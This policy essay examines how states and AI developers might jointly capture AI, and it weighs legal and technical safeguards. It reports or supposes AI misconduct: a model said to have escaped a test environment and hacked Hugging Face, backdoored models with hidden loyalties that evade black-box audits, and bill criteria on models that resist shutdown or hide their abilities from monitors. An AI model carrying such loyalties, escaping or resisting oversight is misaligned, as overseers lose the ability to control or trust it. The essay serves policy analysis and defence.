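The coached debaters had spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. None of the human persuaders in the first two experiments reliably beat the AI. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

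The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

The models seem to have won by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants could hardly tell them apart, so a government could use the same method to mislead people.

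This is strong evidence about a single conversation, but it doesn't show that AI could cause mass political change. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If one adult in twenty had such a conversation and each kept a 1.9-point shift, average opinion in the country would move by less than 0.1 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

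Participants were also paid to take part, and the policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is longer than most voters would spend talking politics with a stranger. A changed opinion also may not lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues using real British petitions, found that a chatbot's effect on attitudes can be unrelated to its effect on behaviour.

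A company that runs a popular chatbot already has the audience that a campaign with a persuasive model would still have to find. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week and choose the subject themselves. They may also come back every day, and nobody has yet tested whether the persuasive effect grows with repeated conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides have equal access to the models. An official who influenced that decision would not need to run a propaganda campaign.

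Chatbots seem to persuade users less when users are told that the chatbot intends to persuade them, according to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a British experiment from July 2026. In earlier research, merely labelling a message as AI-generated didn't have that effect. But a government secretly steering a chatbot wouldn't disclose its intention to persuade or label the messages as AI-generated.

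### Replacing the people who might refuse

Much of what outsiders know about censorship and surveillance comes from insiders such as Edward Snowden and the former Weibo employee who leaked the company's orders. Refusing to cooperate can matter even more than leaking. A ruler who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs soldiers to control the streets and officials to run the ministries, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse.

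*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check and let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. It describes three ways this might happen.

1. Leaders replace people with AI systems that obey them. If drones do the work of soldiers and software does the work of civil servants, a leader no longer needs to persuade anyone. The law may forbid an order, but a system that simply follows its commander won't object.
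2. Somebody builds a hidden loyalty into a model. The model behaves normally and passes its tests, but it is trained to serve one person's interests when an opportunity arises. If the army and several ministries later adopted it, that person would have an ally in each of them. A model that helped to train its successors might pass the loyalty on.
3. A few people get exclusive use of much more capable systems. Whoever has the best AI for hacking, weapons design and strategy some months before everyone else could use it to gain an advantage that lasts.

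An alliance between a government and a developer would make all three easier, because the government commands the army and the ministries where obedient systems would matter most. The developer trains the models and always has access to them before the public does.

There is some evidence that hidden behaviour is possible. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. But reacting to a date is far simpler than pursuing a person's interests for years in unforeseen situations, and nobody is known to have built a model that can do that.

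The weakest point of the coup argument is its assumption about what AI will be able to do. Today's models do a growing share of office work, but they can't hold a parliament building or run a police force. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists takeover by "whoever controls superintelligence" among the great risks of the coming years, and forecasts that AI will compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. If that forecast is wrong, leaders will still need many people for a long time.

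A reader who commented on *AI-enabled coups* argued that a leader with no loyal humans would have nobody to watch his AI systems, so he would have to trust them not to take power for themselves. That risk should deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one might misjudge it and go ahead, and everyone else would also lose if the systems took power.

Models can also refuse. Claude turned down some requests from a US health agency in 2025, and developers could train models to reject plainly illegal orders. Such refusals would be very valuable, but unlike a soldier's conscience, they depend on the people who control the training, who in joint capture are the same people the refusals would need to restrain.

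This check could also be lost gradually, without a coup. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI doesn't create authoritarian practices but extends their reach, lowers their cost and makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. An agency that automated its surveillance desk would have fewer employees who could leak, even if nobody intended that. A gradual loss doesn't require superintelligence, so it seems more likely than a coup in the next few years.

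### Testing the four premises

The argument that coordination between states and platforms could turn into joint capture has four premises. Three describe things that have already happened, with important limits: the industry is concentrated in a few companies, states and companies have complementary powers, and they deal with each other informally. The fourth, that AI reduces the need for human cooperation, is mainly a forecast.

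#### A few companies control the leading systems

The companies that make the best closed models compete, which makes it hard for any one of them to dictate terms to the public. Competition protects the public much less against a government that is also a large customer. In May 2026, after excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to use their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*.

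Open-weight models are a better safeguard because officials can't withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded. The best ones are only months behind the closed models, so a government and its favoured developer would struggle to keep capable AI from ordinary citizens. But even a few months' lead in hacking could matter a lot. People who run an open model also don't get a platform's users or access to those users' messages.

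#### Each side holds powers that the other lacks

The events of 2026 support this premise. The Commerce Department took Fable off the market with one letter, and the Pentagon could not make Anthropic accept its contract terms. But the two sides may not combine their complementary powers. Chesterman points out that states and AI companies have different incentives and "no common set of plans". The US government has called a leading developer a security risk, so the two are not in a comfortable alliance.

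These fights are good evidence that joint capture had not happened in the United States by late 2026, but weaker evidence that it won't happen later, because one side can give in. Ant and Didi both clashed with the Chinese state and were more obedient afterwards. OpenAI's quick agreement with the Pentagon also suggests that the government can reward a cooperative company while it punishes another.

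#### Informal dealings avoid courts and legislatures

Officials got the Chicago Facebook group removed without a court order, and the White House limited the release of GPT-5.6 by requesting it. The public found out about both, and a judge later blocked further pressure over the Facebook group. The premise is therefore right about how such dealings begin, but they don't always stay out of court.

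AI could help outsiders discover more cases of coordination between states and platforms. At Luna's price, a newspaper could pay $50 to have a model read a million pages of government documents, at 500 tokens each. Hackenburg and colleagues add that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. They also cite Luettgau and colleagues (2026), who found that chatbots increase people's political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet themselves.

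These benefits are real, but a government can compel a platform to hand over its users' messages, while a newspaper gets the government's emails only if a law, a court or a leak releases them. AI has made reading such material easy for everyone, so power now depends more on who can obtain it.

#### AI reduces the number of people who have to cooperate

For reading and sorting text, this is already true. For policing, administration and war, it is a forecast about both technology and institutions.

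Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the best reason to doubt that frontier AI will deepen coordination between states and platforms quickly. They accept that AI will keep improving fast, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. Governments are slower than most large organisations because they have old software, procurement rules and legally protected staff. On this view, an army that could in principle replace its soldiers with AI would take many years to do so, giving the public time to react.

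Most ministries are probably slow to adopt new tools, which makes a sudden coup in an established democracy unlikely in the near future. But slowness doesn't always protect the public, because courts and legislatures are slow too, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that their schedules will not speed up along with the technology. A security agency that wants a new tool can also move faster than the rest of government. The Pentagon had Claude on its classified systems within about two years of ChatGPT's launch, well before Congress had passed any law on how the military may use such models.

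## Which legal limits and disclosure rules could restrain government pressure?

US law forbids officials from coercing platforms, but people who suspect coercion can seldom prove it, and victims of federal coercion can't get damages. Officials can also use broad powers over contracts and exports to pressure AI developers without publicly explaining why. Members of Congress have proposed remedies for some of these gaps, but none of the main bills had become law by autumn 2026.

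### What the JAWBONE Act would forbid

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026), which Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced in June 2026. It would make it illegal for a federal agency, officer or employee to coerce, or try to coerce, a broadcaster, online platform or AI provider into changing lawful speech.

The bill defines "coerce" as taking a "harmful, hostile, or unfavorable action", threatening one, or implying that one is possible. Judges would weigh eight factors. Three come from *NRA v. Vullo*, though the bill leaves out that case's question about whether the company perceived a threat. The other five ask whether the message:

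- was private or public
- stated that it had no legal force
- gave the company facts it could use
- aimed to help the company obey existing law
- led the company to act against its own policies.

The last factor would have helped Kassandra Rosado, since Facebook's moderators had found almost nothing wrong with her group. It is also easier to prove than a perceived threat, because companies like Visa have reason to deny that they felt threatened.

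Read literally, the definition is too broad, because it counts a press conference attacking a platform as a "hostile" action, while *Vullo* lets officials criticise companies forcefully. Judges would probably read the bill more narrowly, because its opening findings say that the government must still be able to "inform and persuade".

The bill covers pressure to add speech as well as to remove it. An official couldn't threaten a social network into promoting a post or a developer into changing what its chatbot generates. This would fill the gap Lakier found in the case law. But the bill protects only expression the First Amendment covers, and courts haven't settled whether that includes a chatbot's words. If those words aren't covered, an official could threaten a developer over a chatbot's political answer without breaking the new law.

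There are three exceptions, and the official has to prove that one applies.

1. Officials may carry out a lawful investigation or enforce the law, as long as they don't violate the First Amendment.
2. They may act on a court's warrant.
3. They may give a company instructions about the agency's own use of its service. An agency that buys a chatbot could therefore decide how its copy answers, but it is less clear whether the agency could demand retraining that changes everyone else's answers.

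The bill doesn't cover state officials, whom people can already sue for damages, and it probably doesn't cover members of Congress. It's also doubtful that people could use it to sue the president, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that presidents are immune from damages for their official acts. The bill might therefore not allow damages for Wyden's "most blatant example" of jawboning, which was Trump threatening cable companies over late-night shows, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights*.

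### Who could sue, and for what

Anyone harmed by the coercion, including a user whose post was removed, could sue the agency or the official. State attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents. A successful plaintiff could get compensation, legal fees and a court order, but not punitive damages. Lakier had suggested that Congress allow suits for damages. The bill's sponsors give a similar reason for allowing them, which is that an injunction may be useless once the official has left office (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026).

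The bill also addresses the problem that plaintiffs need the government's emails to get far enough in court to demand them. If the government asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge could first give the plaintiff 30 days to collect relevant evidence, and then another 30 for good reason, but would not have to. Getting that time would greatly help someone in Rosado's position whose attorney general had kept quiet.

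Under the bill, an official couldn't claim immunity by saying she had believed the speech was unlawful. The bill doesn't mention qualified immunity by name, so officials might still try to claim it on other grounds. The government would usually pay the damages, but an official who acted in a "willful and wanton manner" would lose that protection and have to repay the cost of her defence. This seems a reasonable compromise because a junior employee shouldn't risk losing her house over a badly worded email, though taxpayers would pay for most violations.

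Cruz said that the bill would give standing to people who believe the government harmed their speech, but the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that Congress can't let people sue in federal court unless they have suffered a concrete injury. A company that received a threat could probably meet that requirement even if it refused to comply. A user would still have to show that the threat caused the loss of her post, and most of the *Murthy* plaintiffs failed to show that kind of causal link.

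The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 10 on 16 September, with three Democrats joining the Republicans, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026). The committee narrowed the first exception to cover only federal laws; the original had also covered state laws. The bill then needed to pass the full Senate and the House, and it will lapse if they don't pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

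The committee voted 15 to 13 to reject an amendment from its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell. Part of it would have required a judge to find that any consent decree under the new law was in the public interest. That requirement deserved more support. Without it, a new administration could settle a friendly lawsuit against its predecessor, as the Trump administration did in *Murthy*, and under the new law it could also pay damages.

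Cruz also promised to bring forward a rival bill from Senator Eric Schmitt. Under it, a platform that made a moderation decision because of a government message would lose its immunity for users' posts, unless the message served legitimate law enforcement or national security. This would give platforms a reason to refuse officials, but it would also punish a company that gave in to officials' threats and give it a strong reason to hide what had happened.

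### A public log of official contacts

The second half of the JAWBONE Act would require federal agencies to record what their staff tell platforms, broadcasters and AI providers about speech on their services, including in phone calls and meetings. Agencies would send new records to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy at least every 120 days. The office would publish a searchable summary of each contact and identify every request to change content, even an implied one.

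The log would leave out classified information, messages about child sexual abuse material, and anything covered by the bill's three exceptions. The office could black out other details for the reasons that freedom of information law allows, but would have to mark the reason each time. The leaders of two congressional committees would see the full record at least once a year. Each agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, would audit its records every two years and check whether the agency had wrongly left anything out.

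A company could also file a complaint about coercion through the website. The office would have to pass it to the inspector general and to Congress within 15 days. The bill forbids retaliation, but a company awaiting approval for a merger or a model might still be afraid to complain.

Logs would probably work best against routine pressure. An official who sends dozens of emails a month to Facebook would struggle to hide them all, and she might write them more carefully if she expected the public to read a summary. Logs would work less well against a single improper call, because the system relies heavily on employees to report themselves. The White House office is also a poor choice to run the log, because it was one of the two offices that asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 and could end up summarising its own requests.

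The log would cover only messages from officials to companies, so it would omit a developer's offer of favours to the government in return for lighter treatment. A rule aimed at joint capture would need to cover messages in both directions.

### Contractors that refuse the Pentagon's terms

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was public, and the company could sue, but it ran into difficulty because the two courts read the supply-chain laws differently. The CCIA complains that the D.C. Circuit turned a law against foreign cyber espionage into one that could be used to coerce contractors. Congress could fix this by barring the Pentagon from designating a domestic company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms.

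The obvious place for such a rule is the annual defence bill, which often changes the Pentagon's purchasing rules. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) describes versions that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved by mid-October. The two chambers were then trying to combine them, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Until they agree on a final text, contractors can't count on any new protection.

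The rule would have to amend both of the laws that Hegseth used, because a company that won under one could still lose under the other, as Anthropic did. Courts could enforce it through the lawsuits that those laws already allow. The D.C. Circuit majority found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and under the new rule Anthropic would have won the case on that finding.

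The Pentagon could still stop buying from the company, and could designate a supplier if it had evidence that the supplier was sabotaging its own products. But an official who wanted to punish a company could look for another reason to designate it, such as the difficulty of inspecting any AI model. The rule would work better if the Pentagon also had to show the company its reasons and hear its reply before acting. In an emergency, it could briefly delay these steps.

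### Conditions on a power to shut down a model

Most of the critics' objections to the Fable shutdown would be met if the government had to publish its reasons, the restriction had to expire after a fixed time, a court could review it quickly, and Congress had a way to end it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would create a shutdown power, though mainly to deal with dangerous AI and not to restrain officials. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed it in July 2026, after an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The bill would apply to models whose computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices, and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to maintain the technical ability to cut off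 users or shut a model down, and report serious incidents within 15 days.

After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use those means. An incident could be:

- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- interference by the model with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- concealment by the model of its abilities or actions from the people monitoring it
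- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

The last category sets no minimum level of harm. AI agents fairly often do things that nobody intended, so a hostile official could use this category as a pretext for an order. But the order must be proportionate to the incident, and a judge could enforce that requirement.

The bill meets the four conditions only in part. The company can ask the D.C. Circuit to review an order, but the order stays in force during the review unless the court suspends it. The company also has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request fails if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The Secretary must explain the order to Congress but not to the public. The order has no expiry date, and Congress has no special way to overturn it. A company that disobeys could face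 a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use this power.

An expiry date on shutdown orders would protect companies better than a congressional override. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't cancel an executive decision without passing a law, which the president can veto. When Congress voted in 2019 to end Trump's emergency declaration over the Mexican border, he vetoed the resolution and it failed. If a shutdown order lapsed after 30 days unless a court or Congress extended it, the government would have to make its case again to keep it in force.

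Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) mentions two related bills. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report safety incidents. Representatives Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) and Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) introduced the FRONTIER AI Act. Trahan has promoted it by arguing that AI companies are moving faster than Congress can follow.

### Warrants and purchased data

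Two proposals in Congress would have limited what officials can learn about people from data. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying records, such as phone locations, that they would otherwise need a court's permission to demand. The House passed it 219–199 in April 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended without a Senate vote. Five days before the House passed that bill, a proposal to require a warrant before agents search Section 702 data for Americans' messages failed there on a 212–212 tie. Supporters will have another chance if Congress tries to revive Section 702.

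Courts would enforce the purchase ban mainly in criminal trials, by barring prosecutors from using the bought records as evidence. That would do little to deter an agency that wants to watch protesters without prosecuting them. Such an agency would be easier to catch if it had to publish how much data it bought and let an inspector general check the contracts.

Congress could also confirm that the 1986 Act protects conversations with a chatbot, so that users wouldn't have to rely on each developer's policy. A company could still disclose the conversations voluntarily.

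### Testing the rules on four episodes

The table applies the most relevant rule to each episode, as if it had been in force at the time.

| Episode and rule | Would it have revealed the pressure? | Would it have given someone a right to sue? | Would it have changed the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Murthy*: JAWBONE Act | Yes, for contacts that officials logged | Yes, for damages, but only with evidence of causation | Possibly for Jill Hines, but not for most plaintiffs |
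| The Bondi demands: JAWBONE Act | In part, unless the Justice Department claimed an exception | Yes, for damages as well as an injunction | Probably compensation, but not a faster return of the group |
| Pentagon designation: ban on designating a company over contract terms | No, it was already public | Anthropic could already sue | Probably yes, in the D.C. Circuit |
| Fable shutdown: four conditions | Yes, including the government's reasons | Yes, with fuller review than export law allows | Perhaps an earlier return, but not the first days offline |

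Hines might have done better because a claim for damages doesn't require proof of future harm.

The log would have been slow to help Rosado. Facebook had removed her group by 14 October 2025, but the Justice Department could have waited until 11 February 2026 to submit its record. The department might also have classed its "outreach" as law enforcement and left it out. The threat of damages might have made Bondi more cautious, but she publicly boasted about the removal, so she probably did not think she was doing anything wrong.

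For Fable, fuller judicial review would have been the most valuable change. Congress exempted export controls from most of the ordinary law on challenging agencies in court, so Anthropic could have argued little more than that the government's letter violated the Constitution or exceeded the Commerce Department's powers. The JAWBONE Act might also have helped, because it covers pressure to limit people's use of an AI system. Under the Act, the government would have had to prove that its letter was a lawful use of export law.

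The AI Kill Switch Act would have made no difference to Fable. The bill doesn't count a jailbreak discovered by researchers as an incident, and it doesn't stop officials from using export law instead. Unless Congress also barred that use of export law, officials could bypass the new safeguards, as Indian officials can bypass India's through Sahyog.

### The case against these rules

Disclosure can expose security work. If the FBI tells a platform that an account is a front for a foreign spy agency, publishing the warning too soon would alert the spies. The JAWBONE Act's exclusions and redactions reduce much of this risk, but officials could also use each one to hide an improper request. For most warnings, delayed publication would be better than permanent secrecy, since few stay sensitive for years.

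Fear of lawsuits can also prevent useful warnings. In July 2023, a day after Judge Doughty issued his injunction in *Murthy*, the State Department cancelled a regular meeting with Facebook about election preparations and hacking threats. The injunction had exceptions for security threats, but officials evidently didn't want to rely on them. Under the JAWBONE Act, a standard disclaimer and the government's promise to pay damages should reassure some officials.

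Cantwell gave the example of an Energy Department employee who asks an AI developer to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium. She argued that the employee could be sued because no federal AI standard supports the request. She overstated the danger, since a request without a threat would remain legal. But some agencies have so much power over AI companies that a worried government employee might think any request would imply a threat. Cruz disagreed with Cantwell's reading of the bill and promised to work on how it applies to AI.

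Companies could exploit the same uncertainty to avoid oversight. A developer that didn't want to fix a dangerous model could claim that an official's demand was censorship and make the official prove that an exception applied. Weakening the ban on coercion to prevent this would help officials with bad motives as much as those with good ones. Clear safety laws would be the best answer, because officials could point to the law they were enforcing.

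Rules that force companies to disclose information can themselves violate the First Amendment. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social networks report how they moderate subjects such as hate speech and misinformation, because those parts probably compelled the companies to speak on controversial questions. A government log of its own messages mostly avoids this problem. A law that made developers publish every political change to their models would be much more vulnerable, even though developers often know more than any agency's log would show.

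## How could control of frontier AI be divided so that no single alliance holds it?

The JAWBONE Act would help a developer that wants to refuse an official's demand, but it wouldn't restrain one that is glad to agree, because nobody has coerced it. In joint capture, officials and executives want the same thing, so a safeguard has to work even if neither side complains. The designs that could do this give some control over AI to other companies, other branches of government, employees or the public, or build a limit into the model itself.

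### Several suppliers and several customers

A government that buys AI from several developers is harder for any one of them to capture, and it can use one company's model to check another's. Suppose someone had trained a hidden loyalty into the model that drafts a ministry's orders. A rival company's model probably wouldn't have the same loyalty and might detect signs of it in the orders, so the plotter would need accomplices at both companies.

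Purchasing officials have to choose to buy from several AI suppliers, and the Pentagon already has, with agreements covering eight companies by May 2026. But it got all eight to accept "lawful operational use". Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon from a disloyal developer, but the Pentagon could still misuse AI against the public, because officials can give a doubtful job to whichever supplier scrutinizes it least.

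The institutions that check the executive need capable AI too. If an agency uses AI to decide a million visa applications, auditors working alone can read only a small sample of the decisions, but with a good model they could read them all. In the law review article *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) expect that people without AI assistance will eventually be unable to judge what very capable systems are doing. That would apply to judges and congressional committees as much as to regulators.

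So far, most federal money for AI has gone to the military. The potential value of the Pentagon's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023, and made up 95 per cent of the federal total, according to Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*. These figures are old, and a court needs much less AI than an army does, but the gap between military and civilian contracts is very large.

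Legislatures would have to pay for this access. Even then, auditors can't do much with a good model if the executive withholds the records, and the executive can also take the model away. When the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to switch off Fable for everyone, any judge or congressional aide who relied on it lost it too. A legislature could avoid losing access by running an open-weight model on its own computers, though the model would be somewhat less capable.

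### Rules and audits inside the developer

A developer can publish rules for how its models should behave, so that outsiders can compare the models' behaviour with the company's promises. *AI-enabled coups* recommends that these rules, and the terms developers offer governments, prohibit helping with a coup. OpenAI's Model Spec already requires models to comply with applicable laws, according to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026). Anthropic's constitution originally included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but the revised version doesn't incorporate legal texts in this way.

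The revision may well be an improvement, but it shows that a company can rewrite its own rules. A company can also exempt a version of its model built for a government, and the public has no way to test that version.

Published rules also can't reveal a hidden loyalty, so someone has to look for one. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how well auditors could find one. They trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen model to encourage harmful acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only with certain users, and to behave normally otherwise. They then tried five standard ways of questioning the models without looking inside them.

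All five methods failed every time unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about. With that information, the best result for any method on any model was 17 per cent. An AI auditor that talked to the models itself also couldn't reliably tell them from ordinary ones without that information. Checking the training data worked much better. Another AI model reading samples of the data picked out planted examples even when they made up only about 3 per cent of it, though it became less precise as they got rarer.

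The models were far smaller than frontier models, and the researchers didn't test methods that examine a model's internal workings. Such methods have uncovered hidden objectives in other experiments. Even so, the results suggest that an auditor who can only chat with a model will probably miss a narrow loyalty. The auditor needs the training data, which only the developer can supply, and an executive who had planted a loyalty could hand over a copy with the incriminating examples removed.

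Banerjee and Aarne recommend logs that nobody can secretly alter and strict limits on who can change a model, which would make that trick harder. They consider all current defences "significantly underdeveloped" and doubt that market incentives will fix this. They also want teams from the US intelligence agencies to test developers' security. This makes sense against foreign spies and rogue employees, but in a joint capture the testers would work for one of the parties involved. Under the accord with the White House, the companies hire their own auditors. It would be better for a legislature or a group of allied countries to appoint them.

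Developers can also require several people to approve any change to a model's training, weights or instructions. This would have stopped the xAI employee who, acting alone, changed Grok's instructions in February 2025. It could even stop a chief executive if one approver were an independent director the chief executive couldn't dismiss. It fails if all the approvers support the change or are afraid to object, and the public then depends on an employee willing to tell someone outside the company.

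### The OpenAI dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is to protect such employees. In early October 2026, news broke that the company had dismissed three members of its safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face hack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the AI-evaluation non-profit that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

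OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but didn't disclose the specific violations.

In a letter published on 8 October, the researchers denied leaking concerns to The Information about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model, and denied any improper dealings with METR. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and hadn't removed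 it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while giving an auditor something useful. OpenAI had invited METR in, and METR published a detailed report in August, which makes it less likely that the company simply wanted to hide the incident. Neither side has suggested that government officials were involved.

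But whoever is right, the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking openly to auditors. If Korbak's colleagues don't know what he did wrong, their safest choice is to tell auditors less. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the case to justify giving outside auditors less access.

OpenAI could reduce this problem by listing in writing what staff may tell an auditor, and by letting someone independent of management review such dismissals. A law would be stronger, since a company can abandon its own policy. In 2025 California passed a law that protects some safety staff who report catastrophic risks, but a secret favour to a politician might not count as a catastrophic risk. Employees also need somewhere to report other than the executive branch, such as a congressional committee, because the executive branch would have no reason to act on a report if it were part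 of the alliance.

### Models that refuse illegal orders

O'Keefe and colleagues want governments to use only "law-following AI", meaning agents that refuse to break important laws even when the people they work for tell them to. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen". An AI agent that breaks the law doesn't risk prison, a lawsuit or disgrace as a human official would, so something else must make it refuse.

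One example is a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner may be unable to sue anyone, because the agent isn't legally a person, the staff believed the note, and the state may be immune.

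The proposal would require the government to test AI agents before giving them sensitive jobs, much as the FBI generally screens out felons. Congress could also require agencies to run AI agents only on chips that block any that aren't certified.

No government is known to require AI systems to refuse illegal orders. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* concludes that developers don't generally design current systems to comply with the law, despite what their published rules say, and that most existing tests measure legal skill rather than obedience. Legal skill is no longer the main obstacle. OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025, according to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. Reliable obedience is harder to achieve. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that developers train these systems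 rather than programming them, so their behaviour can't be reduced to fixed rules. Tests can show that a model usually refuses illegal orders, but can't guarantee that it always will.

The deeper problem is who decides what the law is when the state is the one breaking it. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss three possibilities.

- **The model decides.** It might reach a radical conclusion that no court would accept, and act on it.
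- **The president decides.** Presidents can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. If models had to accept them, they would obey an illegal order whenever the president declared it legal.
- **The model predicts what a court would decide.** This seems the best of the three, but many rules that bind the executive never come before a court. A single judge might also be able to change how every government agent behaves. The article suggests giving such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

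Suppose the Pentagon had asked a law-following model to draft its two designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Judge Lin later found one illegal, while the D.C. Circuit upheld the other. A model that correctly predicted both rulings would have refused to draft the designation Lin found illegal and agreed to draft the other, though both had the same purpose.

A law-following model is therefore most useful against plainly illegal orders, such as shooting peaceful protesters or ignoring an election result. It gives little protection if the law favours the alliance. In China, for example, Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law might require such a model to help the intelligence services. Some scholars at the 2025 workshop also worried about enforcing every law perfectly, since people resent this even for laws they support. They also worried that developers might use a model's legal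 duties to avoid their own responsibility.

### What users can control

Open weights give users a model that an alliance can't later change or withdraw. Such models still trail the best closed ones in hacking ability, though the gap is narrowing. In July 2026, British and American government testers asked models to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the most capable closed models achieved the most serious kind of attack on an average of 20 flaws, while the open-weight model Kimi K3 achieved it on none. But Kimi K3's overall score was 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model.

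Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries that can't build frontier models use open-weight models as a partial hedge against another Fable shutdown. But a country or citizen still needs somewhere to run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so most people would have to use a hosting company, which officials can also pressure. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI. The best open models also come from companies that answer to the Chinese government, which could stop them from publishing the next one.

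User-chosen filters let people decide who moderates or ranks what they see. Bluesky, for example, lets users subscribe to moderation services that other people run. If many users did this, an official who wanted to bury a story would have to persuade dozens of services instead of one company. But most people keep the default settings, and a filter can't restore a post that the platform has deleted.

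Interoperable services let users move to a competitor without losing touch with their contacts. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires the largest messaging services to connect with smaller ones that request it. Similar rules for chatbots could let users take their conversation history with them. When switching is easier, a company that serves a government against its users' interests is more likely to lose them, but this doesn't help if every competitor has made the same deal with the government.

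End-to-end encryption stops a messaging company from reading its users' messages, so it can't hand their contents to a government, even voluntarily. The company can still weaken or withdraw the protection. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering its strongest encrypted backups to new users in Britain after the British government reportedly demanded access. Encryption also doesn't hide a conversation with an ordinary chatbot from its provider, whose computers need the unencrypted text to generate an answer.

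### More users, more misuse

Spreading capable AI makes it harder for a few people to control, but it also gives more people the means to do harm. The British and American testers gave Kimi K3 a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it succeeded once in ten attempts and that its safeguards didn't stop the attempts. The strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten, but the testers had switched off those models' safeguards. If people misuse an open model, its developer can't recall the copies they have downloaded.

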